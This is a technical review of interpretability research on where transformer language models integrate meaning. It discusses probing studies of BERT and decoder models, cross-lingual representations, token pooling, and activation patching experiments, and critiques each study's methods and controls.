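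These interventions show that the model uses the count and the estimate of the space left. They do not show that every head in the account is necessary, because the first two change the heads' combined output and the third diverts several heads' attention at once. Researchers could test the account further by removing heads. It predicts that removing one boundary head would make the model confuse certain distances from the end of the line but still distinguish others, and that removing the whole set would affect the full range.

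The circuit is good evidence that several heads can jointly compute a quantity that none of them represents well alone. It is weaker evidence about semantic integration, because it mostly counts. The most semantic step is predicting "aluminum" as the next word. For that step, the researchers relied on features and did not work out how heads share the computation.

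## Measuring meaning layer by layer

Experiments on attention heads rarely show where in the network a model combines meanings. Most of the evidence comes from the residual stream, which researchers record after every layer to test what information they can read from it. The idea that later layers hold the meaning of a text comes largely from two 2019 studies of BERT.

### The 2019 sequence: surface, syntax, semantics

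In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes on eight tasks, including several that older language software performed in a fixed order, starting with identifying parts of speech. Each probe labeled one or two short stretches of text using only BERT's vectors for them, so any information about the surrounding words had to be in those vectors already.

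The researchers measured depth in two ways. First, each probe learned a weighted average of all the layers, and the weights indicated which layers were most useful. Second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ from adding layer $\ell$. The "expected layer" for a task is

$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

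Suppose a probe scores 60 with the input vectors alone, 80 with layer 1 added, 85 with layer 2 and 90 with layer 3. The improvements are 20, 5 and 5, so the expected layer is (20 + 10 + 15) / 30 = 1.5.

In 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The "pipeline" picture comes from this order. However, information about meaning was generally spread across the whole network. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform, and the probes solved the harder examples gradually over nearly all layers. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suspect that shallow cues are enough for the easy examples.

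Individual sentences could depart from the usual order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organization, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

Information spread across layers may still be concentrated within each layer. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) measured the similarity between layers in two ways, by matching single neurons and by comparing whole layers. In BERT, GPT-2 and the other models tested, neuron-level similarity mostly rose relative to whole-layer similarity with depth, which suggests that later layers store information in a less distributed form.

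The second study, *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019), ran ten probing tasks on every layer of 12-layer BERT. It concluded that surface features are at the bottom, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. These are its accuracy figures for the five tasks it classed as semantic:

| What the probe must detect | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
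|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.2% | 90.0% (layer 9) | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 77.6% | 88.1% (layer 6) | 84.0% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.7% | 82.2% (layer 7) | 78.7% |
| A randomly replaced noun or verb | 49.9% | 65.2% (layer 12) | 65.2% |
| Two clauses in swapped order | 53.9% | 78.7% (layer 9) | 74.9% |

Only one of the five tasks peaks in the last layer. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies, called the conclusion surprising for this reason. Still, tense and number are largely grammatical, and the two tasks that depend more on whether a sentence makes sense improve in later layers than the number tasks do. The table fits a gradual build-up of meaning through the middle layers better than a concentration of meaning in the top layers.

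Jawahar and colleagues also probed an untrained BERT with random weights as a control. On tense at layer 9, it scored 62.0% and the trained model scored 90.0%, which means much of the trained model's accuracy required no learning. On sentence length at layer 12, the untrained model scored 90.9% and the trained model 69.5%, so training apparently makes the model discard some surface information.

Their last experiment is closer to semantic integration. They tried to rebuild BERT's vector for a sentence as a sum of contributions from its words, each depending on the word and its place in the sentence. From layer 5 onward, the fit was best when "place" meant the word's position in the syntax tree. At layer 12 the error was 0.0278, compared with 0.0305 for left-to-right order, 0.0340 for random trees and 0.0348 for no order. These differences are small. A sum of this kind also can't handle both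 "not good" and "not bad", so a good fit would show sensitivity to structure but not full semantic integration.

Later work on BERT separates the meanings of words from the structure of sentences. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found small units, such as subjects and objects, in lower layers and the structure of the whole sentence in higher ones. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) found that word categories from psychology matched the input embeddings and lower layers best, and layers past the middle less well. Some researchers still treat the 2019 sequence as settled. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) relied on it to choose layer 8 of BERT for its analysis.

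### Decoder models peak before the end

Most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token and can't attend to later ones. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied five decoders, each with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. They fed the models 20-token passages and recorded the vector at the last token, the only vector that can contain information about the whole passage.

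For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how nearby vectors differ. To do this, they compared the distance from a vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its $2k$-th. In $d$ dimensions, the second distance is typically about $2^{1/d}$ times the first, which is twice as far along a line, 1.41 times as far on a flat sheet, and 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions.

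The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, far below 4,096, but it rose to a clear peak inside the network. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models had no such peak, and the dimension stayed low when the researchers shuffled the tokens, so the peak depends on learned processing of connected text.

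Some of the probes used the same tasks as Jawahar and colleagues. Their accuracy at detecting swapped words, replaced words and swapped clauses reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak. The accuracy of classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off there. OPT is a useful check on the link between the peak and accuracy, because its peak came later and its probes also improved later. After the peak, accuracy mostly stayed flat.

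Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. That figure comes from only five models on three collections of text, and the models differ in many other ways.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how useful each layer's vectors are on 32 text classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers because it sets the best of many against one fixed layer, but chance alone would not keep putting the best layer near the middle.

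After the middle layers, Cheng's probe scores stay flat while Skean's task scores decline. This may be partly because a trained probe can ignore information irrelevant to its task, whereas clustering and ranking depend on the distances between whole vectors. If late layers add information about the next token, those distances will reflect meaning less, even though a probe can still detect meaning in the vectors.

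Skean and colleagues found further support for this explanation in image models. An image transformer trained to predict the next patch of a picture also peaked in its middle layers, while four image models with other training objectives kept improving through the last layer. The late decline therefore seems to come from training to predict the next item rather than from language.

Another of their measurements appears to contradict the peak in dimension. They stack the vectors of all tokens in one passage into a matrix $Z$, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ and calculate

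$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Four perpendicular token vectors of equal length give an entropy of $\log 4 = 1.39$, and four vectors along the same line give 0. In Pythia's middle layers, this entropy dips while the intrinsic dimension rises. The entropy describes how the tokens within one passage differ from each other, whereas the dimension describes how the final tokens of many passages differ. Both results are possible if the tokens of a passage come to share content, such as its topic, that distinguishes it from other passages.

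Information about individual words follows a different pattern across layers. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), earlier work on Llama-2 found that the meaning of a word in context was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of 32. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a probe's ability to identify the input token falls toward the middle layers, partly recovers in later layers and falls again near the end. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they probed for the presence of particular words. In code models, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that information about what a program does was easiest to read 50% to 60% of the way through the layers.

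*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that researchers variously measure a probe's accuracy, the similarity of two layers or the geometry of the vectors, so these figures don't all locate the same thing. But their results consistently show that in decoder models abstract content becomes easiest to read before the last layers, usually near the middle. The integration claim is therefore better supported in the content sense than in the depth sense.

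### A shared space for different languages

If middle layers encode meaning rather than particular words, a sentence and its translation should have similar vectors there. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two sentences' last-token vectors and subtracted the average for pairs that were not translations. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated pairs, most clearly in the middle layers.

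They also compared arithmetic expressions written in digits and in words. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar vectors, but "5" and "five" are already similar at the input. "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values. Neither expression contains the number 8, so this could be a simple case of integration. However, expressions with equal values also tend to contain numbers of similar size. Comparing "two plus six" with near misses like "two plus seven" would be a stricter test.

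To see which words the middle layers are closest to, Wu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an earlier layer. They gave 1,000 Chinese passages to Llama-3. In early layers, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation was more likely than chance. Between layers 17 and 31, the English token was more likely than the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern reversed. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, but translations still had similar representations there. A shared space therefore doesn't have to resemble English.

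Acevedo (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, reached a similar conclusion for DeepSeek-V3 with a measure called information imbalance. For each of $N$ texts, it finds the nearest neighbour in language A and records how close that neighbour's translation ranks in language B:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\times(\text{average rank in } B)$$

With 1,000 texts, an average rank of 1 gives a value of 0.002, and an average rank of 500, as expected by chance, gives 1. Across six language pairs, translations predicted each other best in a set of central layers. Semantic information was also spread over many tokens, so studies that use only the last token may miss some of it.

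Overlap between languages can be misleading without a control. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), the shared concepts near the top of Qwen3-32B were almost as active after shuffling as before. They were apparently active for nearly any text, so finding them in two translations was weak evidence of shared meaning.

Similar vectors can also arise when models learn different languages separately. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on only one language. A rotation could recover one model's vectors from another's, and the match was better than in shuffled controls for every pair. Part of the shared structure may therefore come from what people write about in any language.

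The shared space also depends on which languages the model was trained on. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that adding a second language to a model's training data changes where the model places English concepts, most of all in the middle layers. The layers where translations have the most similar representations can therefore also be the ones most affected by the choice of training languages.

### How far context rewrites a word

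Comparisons of whole texts don't show what happens to each word. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that, as a general rule, words that carry little information absorb it from words that carry much. They tested ten models, including BERT and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, on 800 words from 16 categories.

#### Informative words and absorbent words

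To measure how much information a word carries, the researchers inserted it into 150 questions with fixed answers, such as whether the word's gender is male or female. Let $y_{ij}$ be the model's probabilities for the answers to question $i$ about word $j$. The word's information on that question is the distance between these probabilities and the average over all 800 words:

$$I_{ij} = \text{JS}\left(y_{ij}\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{800}\sum_{k} y_{ik}\right)$$

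JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 when measured in bits. If the average answer is 50% male and 50% female, a word that shifts the answer to 90% male and 10% female scores 0.15, and a word that leaves it unchanged scores 0. The final measure is the average score across the questions. Rarer words and words with more specific meanings, such as the names of famous people, generally scored higher.

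To measure absorption, the researchers placed each word in the same 128 sentence templates and compared the 128 vectors at that word. Large differences between the vectors mean that context has changed the word's representation a lot. In most models and layers, the vectors of less informative words varied more. This pattern remained when the researchers kept only grammatical sentences, and when they kept only two-token words. The second control matters because a long name supplies some of its own context.

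Variation is an imperfect measure of absorbed meaning, though. In a decoder, the vector at a word is also used to predict the next token, which depends on the sentence. A common word's vector may vary more partly because the word has more possible continuations.

#### "Newton" and "he"

Absorption is also selective. The researchers gave the model two words in sequence and saved the vector at the second word. They then patched this vector into questions about the second word alone and measured how much the answers changed. In the study's illustration, "Newton" should change "he" more than "she". In tests on groups of words, male and female names had larger effects on the matching pronoun, nouns like "student" affected "who" more than "which", and singular and plural nouns had larger effects on the matching form of "is" or "are".

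Because the patch changes the model's answers, it gives better evidence than similarity alone that the absorbed information can affect later processing. However, it measures only the size of the change, not whether "he" now refers to Newton. The three tests also concern gender, animacy and number, which are simpler than the way "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

#### Heads as gated channels

To explain these patterns, Cho and colleagues split each head's QK circuit by singular value decomposition, as Franco and Crovella did, and split its OV circuit in the same way. With $v_m$ and $o_m$ for the OV circuit's reading and writing directions and $\omega_m$ for their strengths,

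$$x_jW_{OV} = \sum_m \omega_m\,(x_j\cdot v_m)\,o_m$$

A head passes information from token $j$ to token $i$ when the two tokens match a pair of query and key directions and token $j$ also has a component along a reading direction. The writing directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the length of what the head copies is

$$\sqrt{\sum_m \omega_m^2\,(x_j\cdot v_m)^2}$$

If a head has two reading directions with strengths of 2 and 1, and a token's components along them are 3 and 4, the copied vector has a length of $\sqrt{36+16} \approx 7.2$ before the attention weight scales it.

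For every head in Llama 3.2-1B, the researchers measured how strongly each word's vector projected onto the top three directions of each kind. More informative words had larger projections, especially onto the key and reading directions. Larger projections would make these words easier to attend to and increase what heads copy from them, as the general rule requires. But a longer vector has larger projections onto most directions, so a comparison with random directions would help show whether the effect is specific to these ones.

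The researchers then had a language model describe the text that activated each direction. In head 25 of layer 11, one query direction responded to words about festivals, and its paired key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and the researchers interpret this as turning an ordinary pumpkin into a Halloween pumpkin. Setting that pair's singular value to zero disrupted this attention. They did not test whether the model's representation of the meaning of "pumpkin" also changed.

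The descriptions of these directions predicted their activations well, with scores of 0.93 to 1.00, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues rightly don't treat high scores as proof that a direction is meaningful, because automatic methods can also produce convincing descriptions of random directions. The same head also has directions associated with location, so it is another candidate for a polysemantic head.

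### What a probe cannot show

A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it, as Tenney and colleagues warned in 2019. A more powerful probe makes this problem worse because it may compute the property being tested from simpler information in the vector.

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to meaning. Besides testing attention maps under perturbation, Abdelhalim and colleagues examined a common method for predicting the properties of things from word vectors. They used three collections of human judgements, two that list properties people associate with a word and a third, by Binder, that rates words on 62 scales. They trained regressions and small neural networks to predict these properties from BERT's vectors, then repeated the test with shuffled and random properties. They also predicted each set of properties from itself, which gives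 an upper limit for the method's scores.

| Collection | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The first two rows measure how well the ten highest-ranked predictions match the real properties, and the third is a rank correlation. In the paper's results, the real scores are about two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones, although its text describes the two as nearly the same. On McRae, the real score nearly reaches the ceiling. The control still shows that a correlation of 0.30 on Binder can arise without any meaningful link between words and properties, so researchers should report the gap between real and shuffled scores, not the real score alone.

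In another test, the researchers replaced each word's true category with a random one, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. However, the other properties remained correct, so even a method sensitive to categories might have scored only slightly lower. They also report high correlations when the targets were differences in word length. This is a good reason not to equate prediction with semantic knowledge, although the vectors may contain some information about length.

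All of these tests used BERT's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that words have before the first attention layer. They provide no direct evidence about late layers or about how a model combines words, but they suggest using the input vectors as a baseline for studying both. If a probe can predict from the input vector that a raven flies, finding the same property in layer 20 doesn't show that the model computed it there. Tenney and colleagues' second measure avoids this problem by counting only improvements over the input vectors. A probe for integration also needs a target that can't be predicted from separate word vectors, such as whether two clauses are in the right order.

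Rogers and colleagues describe amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers remove a property from the model's vectors and measure how its predictions change. Removing information about parts of speech made BERT worse at predicting words, which is evidence that BERT relies on that information.

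## Changing layers to find where meaning is combined

Amnesic probing doesn't show which layer produced the information it removes. Three recent studies changed one layer at a time to find where a model combines word meanings. One located this in the last layers, another in the middle layers, and the third throughout the network. They changed different things at different tokens, which explains much of the disagreement.

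### Late: sentiment in GPT-2

Hatua ran pairs of short sentences that differ in sentiment through GPT-2 small. Because GPT-2 doesn't output a sentiment rating, Hatua trained a linear probe on the final layer. The probe classified held-out sentences with 95% accuracy. Hatua then replaced activations in each of the 12 layers in turn and measured how much the probe's output changed.

In the first tests, the two sentences differed by one word, such as "wonderful" or "terrible", and the patch replaced activations at that word. Patching layers 0 to 3 had the largest effects, with a peak at layer 0. The effects in these layers also varied little with the rest of the sentence. The study's measure of this variation was 0.038 in these layers and 0.356 in later ones.

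The second set of tests used 8,000 pairs in which a change in context was meant to change the sentiment, including negation, sarcasm and a change of film genre. Layers 0 to 3 accounted for 15% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39%, and layers 8 to 11 for 46%. Hatua concluded that GPT-2 detects sentiment words in early layers and integrates them with their context in late layers.

#### Where the probe reads

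Both peaks could result from information moving between tokens. At layer 0, information about "wonderful" exists only at that word, so a patch there affects everything that follows. By layer 8, attention may already have copied the information to other tokens, and a patch at the word would be too late to change those copies. The early peak would therefore appear even if the first layers did not process sentiment.

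The late peak may come from the probe's position. Suppose GPT-2 combines "not" and "good" in layer 5 and writes the result at the token the probe reads. Patching that token in any layer from 5 to 11 would reverse the probe's output, while patching it in an earlier layer would have no effect. Layers 8 to 11 would then account for four of the seven effective patches, or 57%, and layers 4 to 7 for the other 43%, even though the model combined the words in layer 5.

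Hatua doesn't specify which tokens the contextual patches covered. They can't have replaced the whole residual stream at every token, because that would have had the full effect in every layer. If they covered the token the probe reads, the late layers had an advantage.

The rise in the effect is a better guide to where meaning is combined than its peak is. On average, each layer contributes 3.75% of the total effect in layers 0 to 3, 9.75% in layers 4 to 7, and 11.5% in layers 8 to 11. Most of the rise comes before layer 8, which fits integration in the middle layers better than it fits Hatua's conclusion.

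Four types of "contextual" pairs also don't test context, because they only swap one sentiment word for another, such as "fine" for "bad". Three of them peaked in layer 11 and one in layer 0, so a late peak alone is not a sign of contextual integration. Double negation and the change of genre, which do depend heavily on context, peaked in layers 1 and 2.

#### Inconsistent definitions and counts

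Hatua also tested a hypothesis called "distributed processing", but defined it in two opposite ways. In the methods section, the hypothesis is that effects concentrate in specific layers, while in the results section it is that they spread across many. Hatua rejected the hypothesis because the late layers dominate, but this finding would confirm it under the first definition. Under the second definition, the rejection is too strong because the middle layers contribute almost as much as the late ones.

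The number of contextual phenomena is 10, 14 or 15 in different parts of the paper. The figure of 15 probably comes from counting one type twice, because pairs that contrast a conditional statement with an actual one appear both among the eight types that peak in layer 11 and among the seven that peak in layers 0 to 2.

A more serious problem is the claim that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three most important for 13 of the 15 types. This can't be true of a type that peaks in layer 0, 1 or 2, so the true number is at most eight unless the two rankings use different measures. Hatua relies on the figure of 13 to argue that a single late mechanism handles most kinds of context.

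#### Other evidence from the same model

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* measures next-token probabilities instead of using a probe. The researchers wrote 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences, then copied each layer's attention output at the last token of the affirmative prompt into the run on the negated one. Copying had the largest effects in layers 4 and 5. This design gives late layers less of an advantage because an attention output contains only what one layer adds, not everything earlier layers have added.

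The study's score is harder to interpret. It is a word's log-probability after the affirmative prompt minus its log-probability after the negated one. Copying everything from the affirmative run would make the two runs identical and bring the score to 0. In the main test, however, the average score started at 0.96, and the patches pushed it further from 0. It is therefore unclear what these layers contribute, even if they matter.

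By the study's own criterion, GPT-2 also failed on more than half of the examples in seven of eight sentence templates. Removing the selected heads had raised the score in the main test, but on sentences from another dataset it lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755. The study is weak evidence that the middle layers combine meaning, but it shows how much the method affects where meaning appears to be combined.

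Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative words, and tracked individual words along it through the layers of GPT-2 small. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", both "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and become positive after a few layers. The sign reversed between the first and tenth layers in at least 26 of 27 similar examples. This result comes from observation rather than intervention, but it suggests that GPT-2 does some of the combining at the negated word, before the end of the sentence.

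Models can also store the result at tokens with no sentiment of their own. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token, accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Patching only sentiment words or only the last token could miss this step.

### Spread out: merging the tokens of a word

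In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested whether models treat a word or phrase as a single unit. A tokenizer may split "mammal" into "m", "amm" and "al". The researchers reasoned that if a layer has already combined these pieces into one meaning, replacing their three vectors with one should do little harm.

Their method, constituent-aware pooling, makes this replacement at a chosen layer and runs the rest of the model on the shorter sequence. For a word whose tokens occupy positions $s$ to $e$, with vectors $x_t$, they tried four replacements:

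$$\text{sum: } \sum_{t=s}^{e} x_t \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e} x_t \qquad \text{max: } \max_{s\le t\le e} x_t \qquad \text{last token: } x_e$$

The maximum applies to each coordinate separately. If the three pieces of "mammal" have the values 1, 6 and 2 in some coordinate, the pooled value is 9 for the sum, 3 for the mean, 6 for the maximum and 2 for the last token.

The researchers tested eight models on three tasks: naming a term from its definition, giving a synonym, and giving a broader category. For each model, they kept only the examples it answered correctly without pooling, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points models without fine-tuning lost on the definition task when the researchers averaged the tokens of each word.

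| Model | At the start | One quarter through | Three quarters through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 26.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

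Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose meaning across their whole depth rather than in a single layer. They suggest that training encourages this because it optimizes only the final layer's prediction, so earlier layers aren't directly trained to combine tokens. This could explain why models would combine tokens late, but it doesn't show that they do, since a model could also combine tokens early and pass the result forward.

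They also conclude that larger models are more fragile. This holds for the GPT-2 and Qwen models in the table in the first quarter of the network. But Llama3-8B, the largest model, loses less than Llama3-3B at every depth. On the synonym task, GPT-2 small loses 94.2 points when tokens are averaged three quarters of the way through the network, while GPT-2 large loses only 27.6.

Comparisons between families are even less reliable because their tokenizers split words differently. Pooling shortened the definitions by about 10% in the Llama models but only about 3% in GPT-2 and Qwen.

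#### Little computation left to disturb

The losses shrink with depth in nearly every model, but this doesn't show when a word becomes a unit. The model predicts the answer from the last token, so changing earlier tokens matters only if later attention layers read from them, and no attention layers remain by the end of the network.

One of the study's controls, in which the researchers merged random groups of tokens in three fine-tuned models, helps to test this explanation. The table compares the losses with those from merging words, averaged over the four kinds of pooling.

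| Model | Words, one quarter | Random groups, one quarter | Words, three quarters | Random groups, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 32.6 | 76.2 | 19.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama3-3B | 31.1 | 61.0 | 14.9 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 7.7 | 63.0 | 3.3 | 22.1 |

Merging a random group also does much less damage later in the network, even though the group has no meaning for the model to combine. In Llama3-3B, the loss falls by 62% for random groups and by 52% for words. Much of the decline with depth therefore seems to reflect how little computation remains after the merge.

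Merging the tokens within words does less damage than merging random groups of tokens at both depths. A quarter of the way through the model, the tokens of a word can already replace each other much better than random tokens can. This is some evidence that the model has begun to treat words as units, contrary to the researchers' emphasis on fragmentation. In Llama3-8B, the damage from merging words falls from 25.0 points at the start to 5.9 a quarter of the way through. This would also fit early combining, but the study has no random control at the start to confirm it.

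#### Unfamiliar inputs

Pooling can also cause damage by giving the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Aljaafari and colleagues rule this out because pooling random groups of tokens does more harm than pooling the tokens within each word. But averaging unrelated tokens probably also produces stranger vectors than averaging pieces of one word. A better control would merge neighbouring tokens across word boundaries, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same.

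In one of their two other controls, restoring the pooled vectors to their normal length changed accuracy by less than 3 points in five of six comparisons, so unusual vector length is not the main problem. In the other, they repeated each pooled vector to keep the original number of tokens. Three quarters of the way through Llama3-3B, this reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 5.4%. The shorter and longer sequences contain the same pooled vectors, so the extra loss must come from the repetition rather than from missing details about the tokens. This is strong evidence that an unfamiliar arrangement can disrupt a model by itself.

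Something similar may explain the large losses when only the last token of each word remains. At the start of the network, Llama3-8B lost almost 100 points this way, but Qwen2.5-3B lost only 15. Llama's tokenizer puts a marker before each text, and attention heads often attend to such markers when they have no information to move. If the procedure merged this marker with the first word, keeping only that word's last token would have deleted the marker.

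Merging whole phrases caused much larger losses, and the researchers left out the phrase results for Llama and Gemma because those models became unusable. At the very end of Qwen2.5-3B, averaging each phrase lowered the definition task score by 62.2 points, while keeping only its last token lowered it by 2.4. Almost no computation remains at this depth, so composition can't explain the difference. The prompts end in "is called a", and the last phrase probably includes the token that the model uses to predict the answer. Averaging would mix that token with others, while keeping only the last token leaves it intact.

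### Middle: a shared subspace for concepts

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model gets from a description to a concept. Each prompt gives examples such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin" and ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed by an arrow. The model has to combine the words of the description, since none of them names the answer. With 24 examples, the 80-layer Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly 88% of the time.

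The researchers recorded the residual stream at the final arrow, where the model predicts the answer. In each layer, they found the directions along which the activations for different concepts varied most. These directions changed quickly until about layers 36 to 40 and then stayed fairly similar. To isolate what the later layers share, the researchers fitted one common pattern to layers 38 to 79:

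$$\min_{G,\,W_\ell}\; \sum_{\ell=38}^{79} \lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell \rVert^2, \qquad G^\top G = I$$

Here $X_\ell$ has one row for each concept, $W_\ell$ picks out a subspace of layer $\ell$, and $G$ is the common pattern. The resulting "conceptual subspace" has about 1,180 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions.

#### Patching the subspace

To test whether the model uses this subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the new activation is

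$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

When the final description was corrupted, a patch around layer 42 restored 98% of the lost log-probability of the right answer. Patches around layer 40 restored 91% when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted and 88% when the answers in the examples were corrupted.

Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right answer by more than 1 in the most sensitive layers, leaving less than 37% of its original probability. The model did not fail completely, so other directions must carry some of the same information. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly normal performance in most layers.

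Random subspaces of the same size (1,180 dimensions) had much smaller effects, but they are a weak control. The study tested about 1,480 concepts, so their activations can vary around their average in at most about 1,480 directions. If the researchers fitted the subspace to the same concepts, it lies within those directions and covers about 80% of them. Patching it may therefore come close to patching everything that distinguishes one concept from another. A random subspace of the same size retains, on average, only 14% of the squared length of any given difference between two activations. A fairer control would use random subspaces drawn from the directions in which the activations vary.

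The fit also includes layer 79, just before the output, where the activations must largely determine the answer word. Much of what layers 38 to 79 share may therefore be that word's identity rather than a more abstract concept.

The best evidence for something more abstract comes from moving information between prompts with different examples. The researchers took the difference between two concepts in one prompt, rotated it using a mapping learned from other concepts, and added it in the other prompt. This shifted the answer from one concept to the other almost as well as a difference taken from that second prompt. But each concept has the same answer word in both prompts, so the transfer could involve only the word. Examples that asked for the French word or for a broader category would help separate the concept from its English name.

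#### Heads that build the subspace and heads that use it

Xu and colleagues patched heads one at a time to find which ones matter. When they corrupted the examples, most of the important heads were in layers 17 to 40. Before layer 38, these heads attended mainly to the examples, and after about layer 40 they attended more to the final description and the arrow. When they corrupted the final description, the important heads included a group in layers 33 to 42 and another in layers 79 and 80. This last group attends mostly to the arrow and may turn the concept into a word.

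To find which heads contribute to the subspace, Xu and colleagues projected each head's output onto it. In the early and middle layers, the important heads wrote more into the subspace than other heads, and in directions closer to what it already contained. The researchers interpret this as a construction stage, followed by a stage in which later heads use the result. This is plausible, but they did not remove the early heads and check whether the information in the subspace disappeared.

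They also report that individual heads tend to contribute less in larger models, and suggest that larger models distribute the computation over more heads. But larger models usually have more heads, so the average contribution might fall even if the computation were organized in the same way.

The selected layers aren't in the middle of every model. They begin about halfway through the Llama models, but at layer 50 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often had effects as large as the fitted subspace did. The result is therefore best supported for Llama-3.1 70B, and even there it describes only the final token. The model may combine "Earth's natural satellite" at the word "satellite" in an earlier layer and then send the combined meaning to the arrow.

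### How one process can produce all three answers

Each study uses a different test for integration. Hatua looks for the layers where a patch most affects a sentiment probe. Aljaafari and colleagues test whether one vector can replace several tokens without hurting the model's performance. Xu and colleagues look for a pattern that persists at the final token and determines the answer. A model could pass these tests at different depths while carrying out a single sequence of steps.

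Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, describe such a sequence in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They compared 648 prompts of the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with versions without the negation. By layer 4, a classifier given the activation at the end of the negated phrase could detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before the phrase.

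Around layer 14, attention moves information about the phrase to the final token. The researchers tested this by letting the final token attend only to itself and to the first token, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14. They also found that feed-forward layers between about 17 and 25 contain features that promote suitable answers.

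The attention output around layer 14 already seems to contain a combined meaning. For "not gas", it promotes "solid", and for "not in Asia", it promotes "America". Because attention with fixed weights only adds up its inputs, earlier layers probably combined some of the meaning at the negated phrase.

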